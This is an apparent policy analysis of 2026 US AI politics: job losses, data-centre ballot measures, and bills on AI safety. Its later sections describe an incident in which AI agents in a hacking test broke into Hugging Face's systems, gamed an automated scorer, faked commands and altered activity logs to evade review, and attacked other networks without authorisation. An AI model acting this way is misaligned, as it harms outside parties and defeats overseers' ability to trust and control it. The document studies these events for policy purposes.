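In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik described layoffs to participants and varied the cause, such as new technology, bad management or a move abroad. Participants could choose government payments to the workers, import protection or no action. Support for import protection rose even when technology caused the layoffs. Only the version with bad management increased support for payments.

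That last result fits Deborah Stone's argument that the remedy people prefer depends on whom they blame. The technology result is harder to interpret because participants could not choose to limit the machines. Some may have picked import protection because it seemed the only option that would protect jobs. In both studies, people read about automation rather than losing work to it, and the researchers collected their data before the current generation of AI agents. The experiments suggest that fear of automation alone does not lead voters to a particular remedy, so parties have a lot of room to choose one for them.

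### Data centres and the midterms

The local effects of data centres may matter more to voters than either job losses or safety incidents. Data centres use land, water and electricity, and residents can see and hear them. According to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres on November 3, 2026. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

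Thirteen of the 46 results were rejections of measures that would have favoured a data centre, not restrictions that passed. Ten of the 47 measures were only advisory. Other counts differ slightly. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed 41 measures with one exception, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 with two.

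Voters objected most strongly to data centres when they could picture what they were voting on. The restricting side averaged 81 percent on measures that simply asked whether people wanted data centres, but 51 percent on procedural rules that didn't mention them. Its one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was on a procedural rule requiring a public hearing and independent review for large industrial projects.

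Worry about household bills seems to explain more of this opposition than fear of AI. In a national TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for and Lundry reports, 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15 percent named harms from AI. Data centres also don't pose the attribution problem that makes layoffs hard to legislate on. Each has an address and an owner, and usually needs a permit from officials whom residents can vote out.

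The ballot results can't show that local costs matter more than jobs or safety, because no town voted on AI layoffs or on the testing of frontier models. Many of the measures were also in places where a proposed data centre had already caused a dispute.

Evidence from national surveys is mixed on whether data centres affected the elections for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But about 90 percent said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, only 3 percent named data centres as their most important issue.

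TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33 percent said yes. A similar change in wording might shrink the majorities who express concern about jobs or human survival.

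PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) credits the issue with part of the party's success.

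Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on party choice. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used these advertisements in harder races.

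The promises that followed were mostly about data centres and taxes. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the state's new governor, had called for a pause on them until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions.

### When each harm would prevail

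Job losses are most likely to dominate lawmakers' agenda if they raise the unemployment rate within months and affect many regions at once. A slowdown in hiring would attract much less attention, even if it eventually eliminated as many jobs. Losses during an economic boom could provoke an especially strong backlash. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters would be furious at being shut out of the new wealth and might try to stop the boom. In a recession, by contrast, politicians could blame the wider economy and extend unemployment benefits.

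An incident would probably have to hurt people outside a laboratory, or cut off services they use every day, for safety to prevail over jobs. Investigators would also need to trace it to an AI system before public attention moved on. Under a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, a safety bill with sponsors from both parties may have a better chance of becoming law than a tax on AI companies. That advantage would shrink if Republican voters came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

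Local costs are most likely to dominate lawmakers' attention where mayors, councils and state legislators make the decisions and electricity bills are rising. They are less likely to dominate in Congress, which has no vote on most building permits. But national politicians can use local anger to draw attention to other concerns. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders cited the 46 results as an "unmistakable message" that Congress should listen to the public on AI. He also warned about job security, but the laws he asked for were a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

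## Would AI law driven by job losses neglect catastrophic risk?

Most of the bills that members of Congress have written about AI job losses would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. This does not make them harmful, since Congress can pass more than one AI law. The argument that a jobs law would leave people more exposed to catastrophe has four premises:

1. Law driven by job losses acts on employers, on the use of AI or on displaced workers, and leaves alone how developers build models.
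2. The gravest dangers can arise while a developer trains a model or uses it internally, before any employer has it.
3. Such law comes only after employers have adopted AI widely, which may be too late.
4. Lawmakers have limited time and attention, so a large jobs law would take the place of a safety law.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that lawmakers have limited attention, because otherwise they could pass another law to fill any gap in a jobs law.

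### What a jobs law would regulate

The job measures that lawmakers had proposed or passed by December 2026 mostly fit the first premise, because they contain almost no rules for building or testing a model.

Safety laws have a similar gap. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) compared 32 AI governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, voluntary standards and companies' own safety policies, and found that none set a measurable, enforceable limit on job displacement. A company could follow every rule in the EU AI Act and still eliminate thousands of jobs, because the Act governs individual systems and job losses add up across many employers. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, had a reason to stress this gap because he was proposing a new welfare measure to fill it. But if the finding is right, laws written to address either harm tend to neglect the other.

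The best objection is that a law prompted by job losses can still affect AI development. A heavy tax on AI use would change how much money developers have for building models, and a ban on new data centres would limit their computing power. American legislators have rarely restricted machines to save jobs, but presidents have restricted imports after compensation for displaced workers failed. The first premise is a prediction based on past habits, which severe enough layoffs could change.

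### Where the gravest dangers arise

One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so no employer could have been using it. A developer might let such a model write code for its successor or manage the company's own computers. If the model were misaligned, it could hide flaws in that code or copy itself elsewhere. A rule on layoffs at banks and insurers would not apply to the breach or to these internal uses.

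Other catastrophic risks, however, arise when a model is used. A terrorist would probably need access to a released or stolen model to get help with a biological weapon. Limits on use could also reduce the damage from misalignment that went unnoticed in testing, since a model that employers keep out of power grids and hospitals has fewer ways to hurt people.

But limits meant to protect jobs would probably apply where many jobs are at risk or a union is strong, and these are often not the places where a failure would kill the most people. A rule that kept AI off the telephones to protect call-centre staff would do nothing about a small biology laboratory that used AI to design viruses.

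### Would the law come too late?

Before replacing workers with a new model, employers have to test it, change their procedures and sometimes wait for contracts to end, so layoffs may come years after the model can do the job. A developer can use the same model in its own research immediately. Dangerous abilities could therefore appear at an AI company long before unemployment rises.

However, three states acted before anyone had measured broad job losses from AI, though their rules are mostly for collecting information. Stronger measures, such as taxes on AI companies, are still bills, and Congress may not pass them until layoffs actually happen.

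The timing also depends on how AI develops. If models improve slowly and the most dangerous abilities come last, employers may replace many workers first, and a law prompted by layoffs could arrive in time. If AI speeds up its own development, the labour market may give little warning.

### Is attention limited?

Congress has passed very few AI laws. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills on selected topics, listed one enacted law: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In September, according to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. When leaders allow so few votes, a large jobs bill could easily displace a safety bill.

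The two kinds of bill compete less in committee, though. The U.S. Congress record shows that the House sent Representative Casar's AI tax to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, which handles taxes. The Senate sent the main Hawley–Blumenthal safety bill to its Commerce Committee. Different members and staff can work on the bills at the same time, so they would compete mainly for floor votes and party leaders' attention.

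Concern about one harm might even increase concern about the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should generally assume that one worry about AI doesn't distract from another. For instance, a worker who has stopped trusting AI companies because of layoffs may be more willing to believe that those companies can't control their models.

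The post relies partly on *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested the common complaint that stories about human extinction draw attention away from problems such as biased software and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

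The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

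These results are good evidence against the complaint, but they don't settle whether a jobs law would displace a safety law. The neglect argument makes the reverse claim, that attention to job losses would distract from catastrophic risk, and the article does not report a test of that. The immediate harms it studied also included bias and misinformation. Participants saw a few headlines once, whereas a wave of layoffs would be in the news for months. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured the worries of ordinary people, who can worry about two things at once, but a Senate leader with one free week for AI has to choose a bill.

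If job losses and catastrophic risk compete for attention, job losses may get more of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, while concern about AI rises when people hear about more immediate harms such as disruption to their work.

### Could a tax on AI use speed up research?

A jobs law might affect catastrophic risk without mentioning it, by changing how developers use their computers. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption, according to Thomson Reuters. If customers used less AI, developers would have spare computing capacity, which they could use to build more powerful models.

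An example with invented numbers shows how this could go either way. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for $50,000 each a year. It uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. Each chip that serves customers earns $100,000 a year, so the developer takes in $6 billion. It pays $5 billion for the chips and $1 billion for staff and everything else.

Congress then puts a heavy tax on AI use. The developer passes the whole tax on to its customers, who buy a quarter less. It now needs only 45,000 chips to serve them, and its revenue after tax falls to $4.5 billion.

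| | Before the tax | Developer keeps all its chips | Developer cuts costs to match revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for customers | 60,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Chips for research | 40,000 | 55,000 | 25,000 |
| Revenue after tax | $6 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Total costs | $6 billion | $6 billion | $4.5 billion |

If long contracts commit the developer to all 100,000 chips, it may as well move the spare 15,000 to research, which then grows by 37.5 percent. But the developer loses $1.5 billion a year. Investors might cover the loss if they expect better models to pay off later. If they refuse, and the developer can get out of its contracts, it has to cut back to the 70,000 chips it can afford, and research shrinks by 37.5 percent.

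Research could speed up while the contracts last and slow down afterwards. The slowdown would do little good if the developer had already built a dangerous model. The developer could also rent its spare chips to another company, which might use them for its own research.

The wording of a tax also affects the result. Casar's starting rates are so low that they would probably change demand much less than in the example. The U.S. Congress bill also excludes some research uses, according to a summary. If the exclusion covered a developer's own experiments, research would become cheaper relative to serving customers. Legislators could avoid this by taxing internal use at the same rate, but they would have to look beyond layoffs to see why it mattered.

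### Separate bills from the same legislators

Several members of Congress have sponsored both jobs bills and safety bills, but they treat the two subjects separately in their public statements. When Rep. Greg Casar introduced his tax in August 2026, his office cited unemployment and inequality but did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Four weeks later, he and Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and did not mention job losses in the announcement.

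Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor of the tax, has also worked on both subjects. In March 2026 she co-sponsored a bill on the transparency of large AI models, according to a summary by PRIA. In April she and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a commission on AI's economic effects, according to her office's *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). She later helped write the SAFE AI proposal, which would require tests before internal deployment.

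Senator Hawley introduced an AI safety bill, on testing, with Senator Blumenthal in September 2025, and then the layoff reporting bill with Senator Warner in November. His office also lists a bill with Senator Dick Durbin that would let people bring product liability claims when an AI system harms them.

Working on jobs has not stopped these three legislators from working on safety. But they are among the members most interested in AI, and introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. Because the subjects are in separate bills, Congress can also pass the jobs bill and let the safety bill lapse. The table compares Casar's tax with three other bills whose sponsors cited jobs, safety or both.

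| Bill | Harms the sponsors cited | Effect on training | Effect on internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Unemployment, inequality | No safety rules | No safety rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Job losses, human extinction, surveillance, electricity bills, environmental damage | Limits new computing capacity | Limits new computing capacity |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control, hacking, biological weapons | Bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced AI | Government monitoring |
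| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | National security, loss of control, civil liberties, labour markets | Developers must join a testing programme | No ban, but the government can demand information |

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, before the summer's safety incidents. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, quotes industry leaders and scientists on both job losses and catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

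In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez also raised concerns about surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

The bill would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law expressly ending the ban. That law would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share the wealth from AI with the public. It would also have to protect the environment and household electricity bills, and let communities reject data centres.

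This is an unusual way to join the two subjects, because Congress could not meet the conditions by dealing with only one of them. But the conditions would have only political force, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law without meeting them.

The bill would also leave existing data centres running, and developers could keep training models in them. It would require approval to release a model, so a developer could still use an unapproved one internally. With the supply of computing capped, developers would have to divide their chips between research and customers. Customers might pay enough to get more of the chips, or a developer might favour research because it valued a better model more than this year's sales.

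Another objection is that the industry would build elsewhere. Thomson Reuters reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute expects blocked projects to go overseas, along with their jobs and tax revenue. To prevent this, the sponsors would ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections for humanity, workers and the environment. The ban would put pressure on countries that depend on American chips, but less on China, which makes some of its own.

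### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar justified their September bill entirely on safety grounds. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the recent use of AI to create new viruses. The bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

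The agency would monitor frontier models "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. That wording would cover training and internal deployment, where the most serious dangers arise if the neglect argument is right.

The ban could also save many jobs, though its sponsors did not present it that way. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Such a system could replace a large share of office workers. The ban might also cover models that companies already sell, depending on how the agency read "a broad range".

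In his December Senate speech, Sanders warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. He used the fear of unemployment to argue for rules on AI development, contrary to the first premise of the neglect argument. The bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders planned to bring it back in January.

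### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers both labour-market harm and safety incidents in one definition. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely an advanced model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, scheming (a model deceiving the people running it), and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), the sponsors named labour protections alongside national security and civil liberties.

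The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

In the bill, "deploy" means giving someone outside the company access, so a developer could still use an untested model internally. But the duty to take part in the programme applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run, which would let officials ask for information well before release. The programme would also recommend ways to contain dangerous models.

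MIRI, an institute that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a step towards preventing catastrophe and found only small problems with it. One limit is that developers have to take part in the tests but don't have to pass them, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that had performed alarmingly. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licensing, which Congress would then have to enact.

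The bill covers labour markets much less thoroughly than scheming. Testers can check whether a model deceives its operators, but they can't tell from testing a single model how many people it will put out of work, because that depends on its price, how many employers adopt it and what other models can do. A bill can mention both harms without giving officials the means to deal with both.

### Losing work as a route to catastrophe

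*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that job losses could lead to catastrophe without any model escaping or seizing power. In the neglect argument so far, the two have been separate harms.

Their argument starts from the reasons governments and companies serve people's interests. One is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious one is that governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

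If AI did nearly all of this work, people would lose those forms of pressure. A strike would not hurt an employer if machines could do the job. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in some countries funded by oil revenue. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals, which could spend their profits lobbying against limits.

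People might live comfortably for years while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would no longer be able to change course. Each AI system could be doing what its owner asked, so testing individual models for misalignment would not prevent this.

If this is right, the second premise of the neglect argument is incomplete, because ordinary commercial use of AI could cause a permanent loss of human control. Laws that kept people in work would then help protect against catastrophe.

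### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but disputes that people as a whole would lose economic power. People would still own the companies and machines, so income would shift from workers to owners. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a small group of people in control. The paper's guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A gradual process would also give people time to understand it and respond.

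This objection is more reassuring for people who own a lot of property than for everyone else. Today someone who loses their savings can usually still earn a living, but people with no wages and few assets would depend on the government to collect the tax and pay it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state, which gains leverage over people who can no longer support themselves.

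The disagreement affects which laws are needed. If the critic is right, lawmakers should concentrate on misalignment and on preventing a few people from taking control, and saving jobs would do little to prevent catastrophe. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country could solve both problems and still slowly lose control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out political conflict. The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise in response to what they think AI will do, possibly before it does it. The job bills based on forecasts are an example, as are some campaigns against data centres. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in more ways than these scenarios allow, but this is not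 a reason to expect the opposition to win.

### Which job measures would preserve influence?

Most existing measures that address job losses would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Retraining works only while there are jobs that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Unemployment benefits replace income but not bargaining power, and they make people more dependent on the state.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue to redistribute money and to subsidise human work in important sectors. Casar's bill proposes something close to the subsidy, with grants for jobs in which a person performs the main duties. But a worker in a subsidised job has less leverage than one the employer cannot replace. If care workers went on strike, the government could end the grant and buy machines.

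Public ownership would give people a share of AI profits without requiring them to work. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund's voting shares would protect citizens only if elections still gave them control over the government.

Rules that require people to do particular work would preserve more of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI's autonomy in some fields. The dockworkers' ban on fully automated equipment has a similar effect, because they can still shut down a port. But these rules reduce the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the more companies will try to get around them. A country that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps that need international cooperation.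 The limits would also do little about a misaligned model in a developer's own data centre.

Governments would need different statistics to know whether people were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, neither of which is recorded in layoff notices. A company could keep its entire staff while managers approved whatever the software recommended, and none of the job-loss reporting forms lawmakers have proposed would reveal this.

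## Would AI law driven by safety incidents cover misalignment?

A law passed after an AI safety incident would cover misalignment only if legislators concluded that misalignment had caused the incident, or if they gave officials powers that apply whatever the cause. Experts disagreed about what caused the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, and later incidents may be no easier to explain.

### Four explanations of one breach

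Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames poor security. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility when it "just didn't do the basics". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick similarly argues that the problem was a company that turned off its own safeguards, and that a kill switch suits a different problem, a machine that is too powerful. On this view, Congress should set security standards for internal tests and require outside audits.

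Others treat the models as defective or dangerous products. In *The Great Misalignment*, Gravestein writes that we don't call a toaster misaligned when it catches fire, and that using the word for AI shifts blame away from the manufacturer. The kind of law that fits this view is liability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where whoever does it pays for the damage however careful they were. A court would not have to decide what reasonable care looks like in a field that changes every few months. But courts have mostly applied this doctrine to physical harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubted that they would extend it to AI if they saw the technology as socially useful. If they didn't extend it, victims would have to prove negligence.

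The breach also looks like a crime, but hacking laws were written for human hackers. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main American statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. British law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a system that can hack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Legislators who saw the breach mainly as a preview of criminal misuse might restrict who can use such models, but restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the Trump administration had required limits on cybersecurity work in the leading American ones.

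The misalignment explanation is that training produced models that pursue success in ways their developers did not intend. Some people objected that the models were only doing what OpenAI had told them to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". If this explanation is right, the law should cover training itself, for instance by requiring developers to test for such behaviour and stop if they find it.

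The evidence supports both the security and the misalignment explanations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Ordinary safeguards might therefore have prevented the breach, but they would not have changed what the main model had learned. OpenAI also found that attempts to get around a task's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model, and that training had reinforced them.

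The accepted account of the breach also changed within weeks. In July, the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the agents that attacked were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Anyone who drafted a law in the first week would have misunderstood what the agents were doing.

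### Doubts about warning shots

In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would clearly signal when to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on an experiment in which smoke entered a room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students in groups often sat still for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who waited for one would act "too late to help much, in the best case".

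Governments have since disproved the strongest version of this argument by passing laws on catastrophic risk before any disaster. But the American laws mostly require disclosure, which is much less than Yudkowsky thought necessary. An incident can also make it acceptable to speak up about AI risk, even if it doesn't prove that AGI is near. After OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", a senator who worried about rogue AI had less reason to fear ridicule.

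Cotra thinks July may have been the last clear warning, because later systems could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up problems. About 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but the same trick would mislead a person reading the transcript.

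OpenAI found that some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical in their reasoning. Such written objections make a large conspiracy harder to hide. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the breach, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of deception.

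A small accident may also be a poor guide to a large one. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Astral Codex Ten cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between a model that misbehaves during a task and a rogue model that has left its developer's servers and is evading human control. A law that made tests more secure might do little about a rogue model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives the best reply to this doubt. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A Computer Emergency Response Team was announced five weeks later, and it could help with attacks quite unlike the worm. An accident can therefore prepare people for something worse if they respond by building general expertise. But the team began with four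 part-time workers, and there was no working international network until about 2005.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people recognise a warning shot only if they already know what such an event would mean. According to Platformer, social media users told the journalist Casey Newton in July that the breach was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the models had merely copied hacker stories in their training data. These replies are some evidence for the campaigners' claim, but they went to one journalist on one network, so they are weak evidence about the wider public. A bill also depends more on whether legislators and their advisers understand the event than on whether the public does, and several of those legislators and advisers had been working on AI safety for years.

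Finally, repeated minor incidents could make people less concerned. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report seems to have caused far less alarm than the single breach in July.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, expects repetition to have the opposite effect. He told Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came soon after other "wake-up moments" for American regulators. Research on earlier disasters also suggests that several disasters can open a policy window when a single one does not. Members of Congress were still producing new safety bills in December, which fits this view, though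 five months is too short to rule out fatigue.

### Would society respond?

Some people who want to halt work on superintelligence have listed the conditions a warning shot would have to meet to lead to real limits on AI development. They doubt many events would meet them. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, investigators might never establish where the disease came from, let alone whether the attack had depended on AI. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. The table applies these conditions to the July breach.

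| Condition | Did the July 2026 breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Happens early enough for a response | Probably, though nobody can be sure yet |
| Shocks people | Only weakly, since it injured nobody |
| Happens suddenly | Partly, since the news was sudden but the details came out over weeks |
| Is unexpected | Yes for much of the public, no for many AI developers |
| People blame AI | Mostly, though many blamed OpenAI's security instead |
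| Turns people against AI development | Mixed |
| A policy response is ready | Yes, in the form of several bills |

The slow release of details made the event less sudden. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* argued that the public still had little basis for an informed opinion. Specialists were less surprised than other people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident.

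The evidence is most divided on whether the breach turned people against AI development. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump said of AI companies, "I don't want to restrict them", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, formed an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to build open AI tools for cyber defence, so their response to dangerous AI was partly to build more AI. But OpenAI paused some training and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also lists evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models among the reasons the administration reconsidered its hands-off policy.

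By early December, the breach had not led Congress to pass any real limits on AI development. But the SAFE AI draft, which would let officials limit how fast models gain capabilities, suggests that it was too early to rule such limits out. Real limits are also a demanding standard for judging the breach's effect, since a law that only gave investigators access to AI companies would not meet it but could still help uncover misalignment.

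### Powers that work without a diagnosis

Legislators can give someone else the power to investigate an accident, so they don't have to settle its cause themselves. So far, outsiders have investigated the July breach only on OpenAI's terms. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says agents kept attacking its internal network until July 19 and gained full control of a research cluster. Cotra says the investigators can't rule out that agents succeeded in altering logs after July 13.

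Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, Common Dreams reported. Its investigators could consider the kinds of cause covered by *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework from GovAI: faults in the system itself, such as dangerous training data; outside influences, such as malicious instructions; and errors of reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Developers would keep activity logs and other records for investigators.

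Agents should not be able to edit those logs. In AISI's July test, an agent changed its earlier public activity to make that activity look harmless, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Reports of near misses, in which something goes wrong without serious harm, would give investigators more cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and none of the organisations had noticed. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report regularly and be able to combine and anonymise their reports, so that they have less reason to avoid looking for problems. But companies can report only the problems they recognise. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents sending unauthorised messages, but the managers who dealt with a security problem on July 5 did not know about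 those messages. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for advanced models, which officials showed to companies in August, included no process for public incident reporting.

Access to internal deployment would cover models that never reach the public, such as the main model in the breach, which OpenAI had no plans to release. Toner proposes running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal model regularly, perhaps every three months. In the longer term, governments could place resident examiners in AI companies, as they do in large banks.

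Officials also need authority to update the rules, since today's explanation may turn out to be wrong. Klonick warns that a poor rule can last for years once companies have built their compliance around it, as happened with website cookie notices. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise what companies must report. But officials can misuse broad powers or fail to use them. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government's use of export controls to stop AI models already raises serious due process problems.

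A rule that only prevents a repeat is easier to write. For example, Congress could require companies to cut hacking tests off from the internet. That might have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, whose tests were connected to the internet. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents, and they got out through flaws nobody knew about. The rule also would not cover a misaligned model that a company uses for everyday programming, which often requires network access.

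The power to shut down a model could address more kinds of problems, but somebody has to notice the problem first. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, more than a week after the attack began.

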